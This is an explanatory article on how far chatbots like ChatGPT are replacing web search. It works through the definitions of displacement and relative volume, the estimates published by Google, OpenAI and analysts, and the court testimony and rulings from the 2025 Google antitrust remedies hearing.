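# Are Chatbots Replacing Web Search? How It Is Measured and Why the Estimates Differ

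## What it would mean for chatbots to replace web search

A web search engine finds pages on the internet in response to a few typed words, and Google has been the dominant one for about two decades. In November 2022 the American AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in written conversation. People now ask ChatGPT and similar chatbots many questions that they might once have typed into Google. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree over whether these questions replace web searches or add to them, and published figures for chatbot use relative to search range from under 2% to more than half.

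The answer matters to websites because search engines send them visitors who see their advertisements and buy their goods. It also matters to courts hearing antitrust cases against Google, which have to judge whether chatbots compete with it. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% on 29 October 2026 after a disappointing earnings report. According to Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026), the report had investors worried about an AI-driven decline. Economic forecasters treat the uptake of chatbots as a sign of how fast AI will change the wider economy.

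### Search engines, chatbots and the services in between

A search engine works from an index, a stored copy of a large part of the web. When someone types a query, the engine finds matching pages, ranks them, and shows a results page that is mostly links. The person opens some links, and often rewords the query and tries again. A conventional search is one query typed into Google, Bing, Yahoo or a similar engine.

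A chatbot uses a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. The person types a message, called a prompt, and gets a written reply instead of a list of pages. Later prompts can build on earlier ones, and one continuous stretch of use is called a session. Well-known chatbots include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Without access to other sources, the model can draw only on its training, so it can explain compound interest or redraft a letter but cannot give last night's football scores.

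AI search closes that gap by drawing on web pages. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) defines it as a system that retrieves information from the web and uses a language model to write an answer based on it. The answer may include links to its sources, but the person can read it without opening them. When someone follows a link from a chatbot or a results page to an outside website, that visit is called a referral.

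OpenAI released ChatGPT's full search feature to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to everyone with a free account on 16 December 2024, and to people without an account on 5 February 2025 (*Introducing ChatGPT search*, 2024). ChatGPT searches the web when the question seems to call for it, or when the user clicks a search icon. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for the weekend weather in Positano, Italy, and then for somewhere to have dinner there on Friday night. With a search engine, this would have taken at least two queries and some reading.

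These dates affect how well older evidence applies to current chatbots. A study whose data end in 2023 covers chatbots that could replace a search for how to boil an egg but, for most users, not one for today's exchange rate. Shi and colleagues argue that web retrieval widens the range of searches a chatbot can replace.

Google has put generated answers inside its own search engine. AI Overviews are summaries, with links, that appear on the results page for some queries. AI Mode is a separate conversational page within Google Search. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) calls AI Overviews a different experience from a chatbot, because a customised version of Gemini works with Google's ordinary ranking systems and draws on its index. AI Mode was then an optional experiment for some paying subscribers. PPC Land's *Google I/O 2026* reports that Google opened it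 to all US users on 20 May 2025 and to more than 40 countries that October. By May 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, and people could ask a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue into an AI Mode conversation.

Search engines and chatbots have become hard for users to tell apart. GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) described Google as merging artificial intelligence with traditional web search. The difference still matters for measurement. Someone who moves from Google's links to AI Mode may stop opening websites, as a ChatGPT user might, but is still using Google, so a count of everything people type into Google will show no loss.

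The word "query" has also become ambiguous, because software now runs searches on people's behalf. AI Mode turns one question into several related searches and runs them at the same time across subtopics, and ChatGPT's search feature relied partly on outside search providers at its launch. Replacement concerns the searches people make, not the ones software makes for them.

### Reach, relative volume and displacement

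Much of the confusion about chatbots and search comes from treating three quantities as one.

Reach is the share of people or households that use a service at least once in a given period. In browsing records from US households with desktop computers, Shi and colleagues found that the monthly share visiting ChatGPT rose from 4.6% in October 2024 to a peak near 7.9% over the following months, while the share searching on Google stayed near 49%. Some households may still have searched Google less, because a household that went from 100 Google searches a month to one would still count toward that 49%.

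Relative volume compares the number of chatbot questions with the number of conventional searches in the same period. Schwartz reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026) that Adam Fry of OpenAI gave figures for both reach and relative volume in one interview. Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, and that its "search-like queries" came to roughly a fifth of Google's queries.

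Such a ratio depends on what each source counts. According to Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. A request to define a term does not count if ChatGPT answers it without looking anything up, although a person without a chatbot might well have typed the same request into Google. Counting sessions instead of questions also changes the ratio, since one session can hold many prompts.

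Displacement is the number of conventional searches that do not happen because people used a chatbot. Substitution occurs when a chatbot question replaces a search the person would otherwise have made. Complementarity occurs when chatbot use leaves searching unchanged or prompts more of it, for instance because an answer mentions a product or place that the person then looks up. The displacement rate is the number of searches lost per chatbot question. Calculating it requires a counterfactual, which is what the same people would have searched for if the chatbot had not been available.

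Suppose a person who makes 100 searches a week starts asking a chatbot 25 questions a week. Ten of the questions each replace a search. The other 15 are things the person would never have put to Google, such as a request to shorten an email. The chatbot's answers also prompt 3 extra searches, so the person now makes 100 − 10 + 3 = 93 searches a week. Chatbot questions equal 25/93, or 27%, of searches, but searching fell by only 7%. The net displacement rate, the average number of searches each chatbot question removed, is 7/25, or 0.28.

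Small changes to the example barely affect the 27% but change all the other figures. All 25 questions could be new, in which case the chatbot would replace no searches and still prompt 3 extra ones. Or each of the ten questions that replaced searches could have replaced two. The second case is realistic, since Google recommends AI Overviews for questions that previously took several searches.

| Case | Searches replaced | Searches prompted | Searches now made | Chatbot questions as share of searches | Change in searching | Net displacement rate |
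|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 questions are new | 0 | 3 | 103 | 24% | +3% | −0.12 |
| Ten questions replace one search each | 10 | 3 | 93 | 27% | −7% | 0.28 |
| Ten questions replace two searches each | 20 | 3 | 83 | 30% | −17% | 0.68 |

The relative volume is similar in the three cases, at 24%, 27% and 30%, but the chatbot's effect on web search differs. In one case it increases Google searches, and in another it replaces a sixth of the person's searches.

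Let S be the searches still made, Q the chatbot questions and d the net displacement rate. Without the chatbot, the person would have made S + dQ searches, so the proportional loss is dQ/(S + dQ). Dividing through by S gives dr/(1 + dr), where r is the relative volume, Q/S. If r is OpenAI's one-fifth, the loss still depends heavily on d. If d is 0, Google lost no searches. If d is 0.28, as in the example, Google's searches are about 5% lower than they would have been, and if d is 1 they are about 17% lower. The one-fifth also excludes questions that ChatGPT answered without going to the web, which may have displaced further searches.

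The example simplifies by using the person's old habit of 100 searches a week as the counterfactual, but habits change. If the same person had started a new job with more to look up, they might have made 110 searches a week without a chatbot. A count of 103 would then be a 3% rise, even though the chatbot had reduced their searching by 7 a week. Total searches can therefore rise even while chatbots replace some of them. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that Google's queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, as Huamani reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). That is good evidence against a collapse in the use of Google, but it doesn't show how fast queries would have grown without ChatGPT, and Google's totals may well include the longer conversations of AI Mode.

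People can also use both services without the two being complements. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 308 US Chrome users and found that most chatbot use fell in sessions that also included a search engine, while sessions with a chatbot and no search engine were rare. This finding rules out the idea that people have simply abandoned Google. But the person in the example also uses both services every week, and searches less than before.

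### Which searches an answer can replace

The maximum displacement rate depends on what people use search engines for. The standard classification comes from Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), which sorted queries by intent using data from AltaVista, a leading search engine before Google's rise. People use navigational queries to reach a particular site, as when they type "Greyhound Bus" to get to the bus company's home page. They use informational queries to find something to read, on topics as broad as "San Francisco" or as narrow as "Scoville heat units". They use transactional queries to do something on a website, such as shop, download a file or find a map.

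Broder first estimated the mix with a pop-up survey in 2001. It drew 3,190 valid replies, from about one in ten of the users who saw it, and suggested that roughly 25% of queries were navigational, 39% informational and 36% transactional. Broder also read 400 queries from AltaVista's log and classified 20% as navigational, 48% as informational and 30% as transactional, but called these figures "very soft" because a query rarely reveals its purpose with certainty. Someone who types "San Francisco" may want the city's history or a hotel room.

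Informational queries are the easiest to replace, because a good answer is all the person wanted. A language model can explain Scoville heat units from its training alone, but a question about current prices or events needs web retrieval, which ChatGPT Search provides. Some informational searches will be harder to replace. Nearly 15% of the people in the AltaVista survey said they wanted a collection of links on their subject rather than one best page, and a finished answer is less useful to them.

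Navigational queries are the hardest to replace. A customer who types a bank's name into Google to log in has no use for a paragraph about the bank. A chatbot could supply the link, but that would save no effort. Analysts still count these queries in Google's total, so chatbot use looks smaller than it would if they compared it only with the queries a chatbot could answer.

Chatbots can complete some transactional queries but not others. Buying a pair of shoes still ends at a shop's checkout, and Shi and colleagues note that users must go to the platform itself to watch a YouTube video or join a Reddit discussion. But someone who once searched for an online tool like Microsoft Math Solver can now have ChatGPT solve the equation. Some transactions also now require fewer steps on the provider's site. The booking features that Google announced in May 2026 gather prices and availability for services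 such as private karaoke rooms and leave only the final step to the provider's site.

If the AltaVista shares still held, a chatbot that took over every informational query and nothing else would remove between 39% and 48% of searches. The shares almost certainly don't hold exactly, because a good part of AltaVista searches in 2001 were for downloading files, and people have since moved much of their browsing into apps. The mix also varies from person to person. A chatbot could replace many of the searches of someone who uses Google mostly to look things up, but very few of those of someone who uses it mostly to get to Reddit and YouTube, even if both ask ChatGPT the same number of questions.

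## Query counts published by Google and OpenAI

The most widely quoted ratios of chatbot use to search start from totals published by Google and OpenAI, the only companies that can count every Google search and every ChatGPT prompt, respectively. The ratios analysts calculate from these totals range from 4% to 18%, mostly because analysts disagree about which prompts resemble searches. In November 2026 OpenAI published its own ratio, one-fifth, without explaining the calculation.

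### The two totals

Google announced in early 2025 that people make more than 5 trillion searches a year. Stox's *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, written for Ahrefs, which sells software to search marketers, converts this into 13.7 billion a day. That is a minimum, because Google said "more than" 5 trillion. The figure also predates the opening of AI Mode to all US users in May 2025, so it includes few AI Mode conversations, if any. A newer total might include many.

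As of July 2025, OpenAI's total was about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week, or roughly 2.5 billion a day, from more than 700 million weekly users, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. OpenAI counts each prompt as one message, so the average weekly user sent three to four prompts a day.

Dividing ChatGPT's daily prompts by Google's daily searches gives 2.5/13.7, or 18%. Gizmodo's *Is This the End of Google As We Know It?* reported a similar ratio that summer, one sixth. But this treats every prompt as a search, including requests to write a wedding speech or fix a spreadsheet formula. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reported that Adam Fry, who leads consumer products for ChatGPT at OpenAI, said people first used it mostly for writing and coding help, which they don't typically use a search engine for. Since only some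 prompts are like searches, the 18% is useful as an upper limit on the ratio of search-like prompts to Google searches in mid-2025.

### How much of ChatGPT use resembles searching

The main evidence on what people ask ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. In September 2025, the company and economists from Harvard and Duke published *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. It uses a representative sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, though Stox puts the number at 1.5 million. The sample covers only consumer plans.

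To protect users' privacy, a large language model classified the messages and no person read them. The model followed written instructions that OpenAI still uses for Signals, its regular release of usage data. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the model gives each message one of 23 detailed labels, which OpenAI then groups into seven broader topics, including seeking information, writing, practical guidance and technical help. A separate classifier labels what the user wants from the exchange. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, "doing" as wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without wanting either.

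Chatterji and colleagues found that information-seeking messages rose from 14% to 24% of the total in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24% and practical guidance stayed at around 29%. Under their other classification, 51.6% of messages were labeled "asking".

The 24% is probably too low as a measure of search-like use, because many ordinary Google searches fall under other topics. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) lists how-to advice, tutoring, and health and fitness questions under practical guidance. The 24% therefore excludes a question about how to unblock a sink, which is a typical Google query. Translation counts as writing, and maths help as technical help. The 51.6% captures more of these questions, but it also includes requests for advice that many people would never have put to a search engine, such as whether to accept a particular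 job offer.

Misclassification matters less than these choices about what to include. If the language model wrongly labelled 5% of all messages as information-seeking, it would add 125 million messages a day to the count, less than 1% of Google's volume. Moving from the 24% definition to the 51.6% one adds about 690 million messages a day.

Signals also leaves out messages from business and enterprise accounts, from people who have deleted their accounts, and from people who don't let OpenAI train on their data. It covers only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, so it misses teenagers, who presumably send a lot of homework questions.

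OpenAI released newer figures on 26 October 2026. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one in five consumer messages now seek information, roughly as many as ask for writing. This share isn't comparable with the earlier 24%, because OpenAI raised its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and recalculated the earlier months. The effect on other measures was large. The 2025 paper put non-work messages at more than 70% by June 2025, whereas the recalculated series puts them at 67.8% as late as September 2026. In the new series, the information-seeking share has risen since 2024, but by less than the older data suggested.

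### From 18% down to 4%

Stox applied three definitions of a search to the July 2025 total. They give the following ratios to Google's 13.7 billion searches a day.

| What counts as a search | Share of ChatGPT prompts | Prompts a day | Ratio to Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 100% | 2.5 billion | 18% |
| Anything people traditionally searched for on Google, in Stox's judgement | 65% | 1.63 billion | 12% |
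| "Asking" messages | 51.6% | 1.29 billion | 9% |
| "Seeking information" messages | 24% | 0.6 billion | 4% |

Ahrefs' 12% comes from the same data as the 4%. Stox argued that people use Google to translate, calculate and solve coding problems as well as to find facts. Ahrefs records hundreds of millions of translation searches every month. Stox went through the examples in OpenAI's research and judged that 65% of ChatGPT use was for tasks people had traditionally done with Google. The reasoning is sensible, but the 65% is one consultant's judgment, and someone else might have settled on 50% or 75%.

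The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. Stox cites an estimate that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, handles 1.2 billion searches a day, and concludes that ChatGPT has overtaken it. That is true on the 65% definition, but on the 24% definition ChatGPT has reached only half of Bing's volume. The figure for Bing is also uncertain. At 1.2 billion it would have 9% of Google's volume, but Kantrowitz, the journalist who interviewed Fry in November 2026, put Bing's share of search at 5%, as Schwartz reported, and Microsoft's chief executive put it at about 3% in 2023. Since estimates comparing two conventional search engines can differ by a factor of two or three, a similar spread for ChatGPT is not surprising.

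The ratios in the table also compare ChatGPT's prompts with all Google searches, including navigational ones that a chatbot could hardly replace. Broder's AltaVista studies found in 2001 that 39% to 48% of searches were informational. If the same is roughly true of Google, it handles between 5.3 and 6.6 billion informational searches a day, and ChatGPT's 600 million information-seeking prompts equal 9% to 11% of those, compared with 4% of all searches. The 2001 shares are surely out of date, but the 4% understates how ChatGPT compares with Google for looking things up unless nearly all Google searches are now informational.

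Peec, a marketing analytics company, published a range of 4% to 12% in October 2025 to correct a much lower figure of 0.6% from Ahrefs' click data. The Ahrefs figure compares the visits websites receive from ChatGPT with those they receive from Google. It makes ChatGPT look very small because people who get a full answer rarely need to open a link.

Peec reached its range by two routes. The first is the calculation in the last row of the table, with Google rounded up to 14 billion searches a day, which gives 4.3%. The other starts from the clicks and works backwards. The number of visits a service sends to websites equals the number of questions people ask it multiplied by the share of questions that lead to a click. So the ratio of ChatGPT questions to Google searches is

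ratio of visits × (Google's click rate / ChatGPT's click rate).

Peec assumed that about 40% of Google searches and about 5% of ChatGPT questions lead to a click on an outside website. With a visit ratio of 0.6%, ChatGPT questions would equal 0.6% × 40/5, or 4.8%, of Google searches. Peec reports 4.6%, presumably from a less rounded visit ratio. If only 2% of ChatGPT questions lead to a click, the result is 0.6% × 40/2, or 12%.

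Peec presents the two routes as converging, but the agreement depends heavily on the 5% click rate it assumes. Peec took that figure partly from measurements of Google's AI Mode, where another company found click rates of 3.8% to 5.4%, and partly from Semrush, a marketing data company, which found around 3% to 7%. Across Semrush's range, the same formula gives results from 3.4% to 8%. The 12% at the top of Peec's range matches Stox's estimate, but this doesn't confirm either one, because they rest on separate assumptions that could each be wrong. Stox's depends on a judgement about which prompts resemble searches, and Peec's depends on an assumption about how seldom ChatGPT users click.

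Another marketing company, seoClarity, put the share at 7.5%, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026). That falls within Peec's range, as would almost any estimate that excludes writing and coding.

### OpenAI's one-fifth

Fry gave the one-fifth figure to Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology on 2 November 2026, at a dinner that OpenAI hosted in New York. One-fifth of 13.7 billion is about 2.7 billion searches a day, which is more than the total number of prompts of every kind that people sent to ChatGPT on an average day in July 2025. Google's volume has grown since early 2025, so the true figure may be higher. If Google now handles 15 billion searches a day, a fifth would be 3 billion.

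Fry didn't say which figure for Google the comparison used, or which period or region it covered. A fifth of Google's searches worldwide would be far more than a fifth of its searches in the United States. OpenAI is a private company, so there is no public filing to check the number against. It also sells advertising in ChatGPT and may begin a stock market listing early in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Verge's report on the event. OpenAI therefore has a reason to report a large number, just as Google has a reason to tell its investors that queries are growing quickly.

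Reports of Fry's remarks give two definitions of a search. The Verge reported the one already described, a question that sends ChatGPT to the web. In Ehsan's account, a search is basically anything a person would once have taken to a traditional search engine.

These definitions only partly overlap. A request to define a term counts only under Ehsan's version. A request for a ten-page briefing on battery manufacturers would probably lead ChatGPT to search the web, but nobody would have typed it into Google as a single query.

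If The Verge's version is right, the count depends partly on the software, because ChatGPT can search the web without being asked to. A new model that searched the web more often would raise the count even if people typed the same prompts. Semrush found that ChatGPT used web search for 34.5% of queries in February 2026, down from 46% in late 2024, according to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*.

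Some arithmetic helps to show which definition fits the one-fifth better. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by autumn 2026. If they sent as many prompts each as weekly users did in July 2025, the daily total would be about 4.3 billion. With Semrush's 34.5%, about 1.5 billion of those prompts would trigger a web search, which is 11% of Google's 13.7 billion. To reach a fifth under the web-search rule, something else must have changed:

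- the average weekly user now sends 6.6 prompts a day instead of 3.6; or
- ChatGPT now searches the web for 64% of prompts instead of 34.5%; or
- OpenAI compared itself with a figure for Google about half as large, perhaps because it covers fewer countries or excludes some kinds of search.

Smaller changes of all three kinds could also combine. Fry did say that over the past year users had begun asking more about people, places, products, finance and health, where answers need to be current. That would raise the web-search share. Semrush's figure is for the United States, and the share may be higher elsewhere.

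The broader definition needs no such changes. Stox's 65% of 4.3 billion prompts is 2.8 billion, or 20% of Google's 13.7 billion. The match with Fry's one-fifth may be a coincidence, and the share falls to 19% if Google's volume has grown to 15 billion. The Ahrefs estimate of 12% doesn't really conflict with Fry's figure, though Ehsan treats the gap as a sign that OpenAI's number is inflated. The 12% uses prompts from July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and growth in users alone is enough to raise it to about a fifth. Neither estimate can show whether the broad definition is the right one. On the narrow definition, with one in five messages seeking information, the same 4.3 billion prompts yield only 860 million searches a day, or 6% of Google's volume.

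The two companies may also count some of the same activity. The Verge suggests that ChatGPT's search feature probably still relies heavily on Bing, alongside OpenAI's own index, and mentions speculation that some queries go to Google. If the speculation is right, and if Google includes such automated requests in its totals, part of ChatGPT's growth would appear as growth in Google searches.

### Why both totals can rise

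In October 2026, Pichai said Google's query growth was the fastest in five years, but he did not give a growth rate. Search revenue also grew, though more slowly each quarter. Ehsan reports that it rose 19% year over year in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when it reached $63.35 billion, up from $56.57 billion a year earlier.

Philipp Schindler, Alphabet's chief business officer, said that AI Mode held back revenue because it earns less. People moving from ordinary results to AI Mode could therefore slow revenue growth even if no searches moved from Google to ChatGPT. Ehsan interprets the figures as showing that Search as a whole now earns less per query, but that follows only if queries grew by more than 12%. If they grew by 15%, revenue per query fell by a little under 3%, whereas if they grew by 10%, it rose by nearly 2%.

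Revenue can be weak when chatbots have replaced no searches, and it can also stay strong when they have replaced many. Advertisers pay to reach someone searching for running shoes or car insurance, but few will pay much to reach someone looking up Scoville heat units. If chatbots mainly replace the second kind of search, Google could lose a sizeable share of its queries and very little revenue.

Query growth is closer to the question but has the same problem. If Google's daily count rises by 10% in a year, from 13.7 to 15.1 billion, people may have had 10% more to look up, with chatbots making no difference. Or searches might have grown by 15% without chatbots, to 15.8 billion, but chatbots took away 1.4 billion and follow-up questions in AI Mode added 0.7 billion. Google could truthfully announce growth of 10% in both cases, but in the second, chatbots have removed 9% of the searches people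 would otherwise have made. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how many queries come from AI Mode and how fast demand would have grown without chatbots, and neither can be worked out from a single total.

ChatGPT's rising total is no better as evidence of whether chatbots are replacing search. Some of the growth comes from uses that have little to do with searching. Requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% of consumer messages in July 2024 to 8.8% in September 2026, according to Rijo. Some comes from new users, who may be asking questions they would never have typed into Google. OpenAI's records don't show what its users would have searched for without ChatGPT, and Google's query logs don't include the questions that people took elsewhere.

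## Court testimony and regulators' findings

In the spring of 2025, executives from Google, Apple and OpenAI testified in a US antitrust case about how chatbots were affecting search. They disclosed details that company totals leave out, such as the trend in a single browser and Google's own tracking of whether chatbots take queries from it. Each witness's employer had a large financial stake in the outcome of the case.

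The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, through agreements that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. A hearing on remedies ran from 22 April to 9 May 2025. Chatbots had barely featured in the case until then. Mehta wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that no witness at the first trial, in autumn 2023, had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, whereas the first witness at the remedies hearing did.

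### Searches in Safari

Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in court on 7 May 2025 that "last month, our search volume actually went down", for the first time in about 22 years, as Vasant (2025) reported in *Apple exec testimony on search volume drop hurts Google stock price*. He attributed the drop to people using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. Apple has good reason to track searches in Safari, its browser, because Google pays it a share of search revenue to be the default search engine there.

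Google published a reply the same day, saying it continued to see overall query growth, including "an increase in total queries coming from Apple's devices and platforms". It added that people were searching in new ways, "whether from browsers or the Google app", by voice, or with Google Lens, which searches from a picture.

Both statements can be true, because Safari is only one route to Google on an Apple device. Suppose that in April 2024 a group of Apple users made 1,000 Google searches, 700 in Safari and 300 through the Google app, Chrome and other routes. If by April 2025 their Safari searches had fallen by 1% to 693 and the others had risen by 10% to 330, their total would have risen to 1,023, which is consistent with both the fall Cue reported in Safari and the overall rise Google reported.

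Siegler, in *Trying to Solve the Apple Safari Google Search Riddle*, thought this was the most likely explanation. Siegler, a former partner at Google's venture fund, does most iPhone searches in Firefox Focus, a browser from Mozilla. Siegler also suggested that Safari itself might be losing users, or that the fall might have come from China, where Google doesn't operate and Baidu is Safari's default. The Chinese explanation is unlikely because Mehta's opinion, citing the transcript, describes the fall as one in Google queries. Some evidence suggests that Safari is losing users. *Searches on Safari dipped for the first time in 22 years* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Douglas Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, cited StatCounter figures in which Safari's share of browser use fell from 37% to 31% between 2020 and early 2025 while Chrome's rose from 47% to 53%. But those shares cover five years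 and many kinds of device, so they can't show whether iPhone owners changed browsers in April 2025.

Google's reply did not mention Safari or give any figures, as Search Engine Land noted in *Google searches in Apple's Safari fall for first time in 22 years*. The publication also asked whether Google counts a query when one of its AI answers links to another page of Google results. If it does, total queries could rise without people deciding to search more often.

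Cue's evidence is also incomplete, because neither his published remarks nor Mehta's opinion gives the size of the fall or the period he compared April with. He presumably meant April 2024, because a fall from one month to the next could hardly have been the first in 22 years. Even then, the fall could have been 0.1% or 5%, since either would have ended the run of growth.

A small fall could also hide a larger effect. In the example, Safari searches fell by 7. If they would otherwise have grown by 3%, to 721, the shortfall was 28. All 28 might have gone to ChatGPT, or all 28 to the Google app, in which case chatbots replaced none of them. Apple can count Safari searches, but the count doesn't show where the missing ones went. The fall is therefore much better established than its cause. Cue described the fall under oath from Apple's own records, and Google didn't deny it. To explain it, he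 cited the growth of AI services and said, "I use it at times".

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Investors reacted within hours. Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9.4% during the day (Oreskovic, 2025, *An Apple exec's words took a bite out of Google*) and closed down 7.51% at $152.80 (Vasant). Estimates of the lost market value ranged from about $140 billion (Vasant) to more than $170 billion (an AFP report carried by CTV News).

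The drop is poor evidence of how many searches chatbots had replaced, because investors also learned from Cue's testimony that Apple was "actively looking at" adding AI search services to Safari and expected to do so within a year. That threatened Google's default position on the iPhone, which matters to Google's revenue whether or not anyone has stopped searching. Oreskovic's account gave this threat at least as much weight as the fall in searches. Anmuth told clients the next day that AI providers presented more competition, but that Google could manage it.

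### Testimony on how far chatbots and search overlap

In court, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, and Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, both compared the two services to a Venn diagram, with some uses in common and others unique to each. Turley called asking questions one of the core uses of ChatGPT. Reid listed homework help, brainstorming and companionship as tasks for which people typically choose a chatbot. According to an internal OpenAI document quoted by the court, users "don't yet use ChatGPT for the full range of Search needs".

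The hearing also produced a rare set of Google estimates of daily queries to several chatbots, as of 28 March 2025. Sissie Hsiao, a Google executive who testified about the Gemini app, discussed the figures in court. The last column compares them with the 13.7 billion daily searches implied by Google's published total.

| Chatbot | Google's estimate of daily queries | Ratio to Google searches |
|---|---|---|
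| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | 9% |
| Meta AI | over 200 million | 1.5% |
| Gemini | 140 million | 1% |
| Grok | 75 million | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek | 50 million | 0.4% |
| Perplexity | 30 million | 0.2% |

Together the six come to about 12% of Google's volume, counting every kind of prompt. The ChatGPT figure is less than half of the 2.5 billion daily messages that OpenAI reported for July 2025. ChatGPT was growing fast, but the gap is large for four months of growth, and Google may have underestimated ChatGPT's volume.

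Hsiao gave the testimony that comes closest to a measure of displacement. Google tracks what it calls "cannibalization" of its search engine by chatbots, and Hsiao testified that the Gemini app was not diverting queries from Google Search to a significant degree. Google is well placed to know, since it holds records of both services. But Gemini then received only 140 million queries a day, so even if every one had replaced a Google search, it would have replaced only about 1% of Google's searches. Hsiao's testimony is therefore compatible with a large share of Gemini questions replacing searches, and it doesn't establish how many searches ChatGPT was replacing at more than eight times Gemini's size.

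Hsiao also testified that chatbots had not yet taken commercial queries, such as searches for products to buy, and Cue agreed that chatbots hadn't mastered them. Commercial queries earn Google the most, which may help explain why its revenue kept growing. The witnesses expected chatbots to take more of them. Pichai saw no fundamental difference between commercial and other queries and pointed to ChatGPT's new shopping features. The growth in product questions that Fry reported in November 2026 suggests that the testimony about commercial queries may already be out of date.

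Navigational queries remained mostly with search engines. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity testified that they were not a core use of its service. Mehta had found in the 2024 ruling that nearly 12% of all Google queries were navigational, including the five most common, well below the 20% to 25% that Broder found on AltaVista in 2001. If the two classifications are comparable, navigational queries, which are less likely to move to chatbots, make up a smaller share of Google's traffic than the older figures suggest.

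Witnesses said less about whether chatbots prompt extra searches. Under some answers, the Gemini app showed a "G" button that led to related Google searches. Hsiao said users very rarely clicked it, and that Gemini sent little or no meaningful traffic to Search. Hsiao considered it a product failure if someone had to search after using Gemini. The clicks give only a minimum count of the searches Gemini prompts, though, because a person can read an answer and then open a new tab to look up a hotel it mentioned.

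Reid testified that people who use AI Overviews search more, and that Google queries in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews appeared in 2024. The opinion does not make clear whether this was the total growth in US queries or only the part that Google attributed to AI Overviews. If it was the total, US search was growing slowly in early 2025, which would be consistent with some loss to chatbots. The effect of AI Overviews alone would have no bearing on what people did with ChatGPT.

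The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) cites Turley's testimony that AI Overviews far outnumbered ChatGPT searches because of the defaults Google held. It puts AI Overviews at almost thirty times Perplexity's volume in December 2024, but the public version omits the corresponding figure for ChatGPT. AI Overviews appear without users asking for them, so the number shown is a weak guide to how many people wanted a generated answer.

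### What each side stood to gain

Google benefited in court from appearing threatened by AI. Its lawyers argued that the AI field was highly competitive and that tough remedies would make it harder for Google to compete. Cue was Google's own witness, and AFP judged that his testimony had strengthened Google's defence. The testimony also frightened Alphabet's shareholders, which gave Google an equally strong reason to announce that queries were growing. Google also argued that the remedies should not extend to chatbots because they lay outside the markets in the case. Stressing the differences between chatbots and search engines helped that argument.

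Apple wanted to keep its distribution payments from Google, which came to an estimated $20 billion in 2022 and which the government had asked Mehta to ban. Cue told the court that losing the money would mean fewer products and fewer engineers, and said he had "lost sleep" over it, according to Courthouse News' *Apple exec testifies AI may replace iPhones in 10 years* (2025). Evidence that new technology was already weakening Google made a ban look less necessary. Apple was also talking to Perplexity, OpenAI and Google about AI services for its devices, and it could bargain harder if all of them looked like plausible partners.

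These interests should lower confidence in Cue's explanation more than in the reported fall in Safari searches. A false claim about Apple's records would have been a serious matter under oath, but nobody could prove his opinion about the cause wrong. The news was also bad for Apple, whose income from Google depends on searches made in Safari. Apple's shares fell by 1% to 2% that day.

OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results to improve ChatGPT's answers, and Google had declined. Turley testified that OpenAI would buy Chrome if Mehta forced Google to sell it. So OpenAI gained from presenting ChatGPT as a capable rival that lacked data and distribution. The government wanted the remedies to protect AI companies without conceding that those companies had already restored competition in search. Its counsel told the court that chatbots and search were "different but overlapping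 products" and that AI was not a replacement for search today.

Google, OpenAI and the government all accepted that chatbots and search engines overlapped in part, and none argued that chatbots had replaced search engines by the spring of 2025. These points are the safest to rely on because opponents agreed on them.

### What Judge Mehta found

Mehta's remedies ruling of 2 September 2025 describes tens of millions of people using chatbots "to gather information that they previously sought through internet search". This is a finding of substitution, but Mehta did not estimate how many searches chatbots had replaced. He also found that chatbots were "not yet close" to replacing search engines and "may be having some impact" on their use.

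The main evidence that chatbots had affected search was Cue's testimony. Mehta wrote in one passage that the Safari decline was "perhaps" due to chatbots and in a later one that it was "likely" due to them. In the later passage he was explaining why the remedies should cover AI companies, and the opinion cites no additional data for the stronger word.

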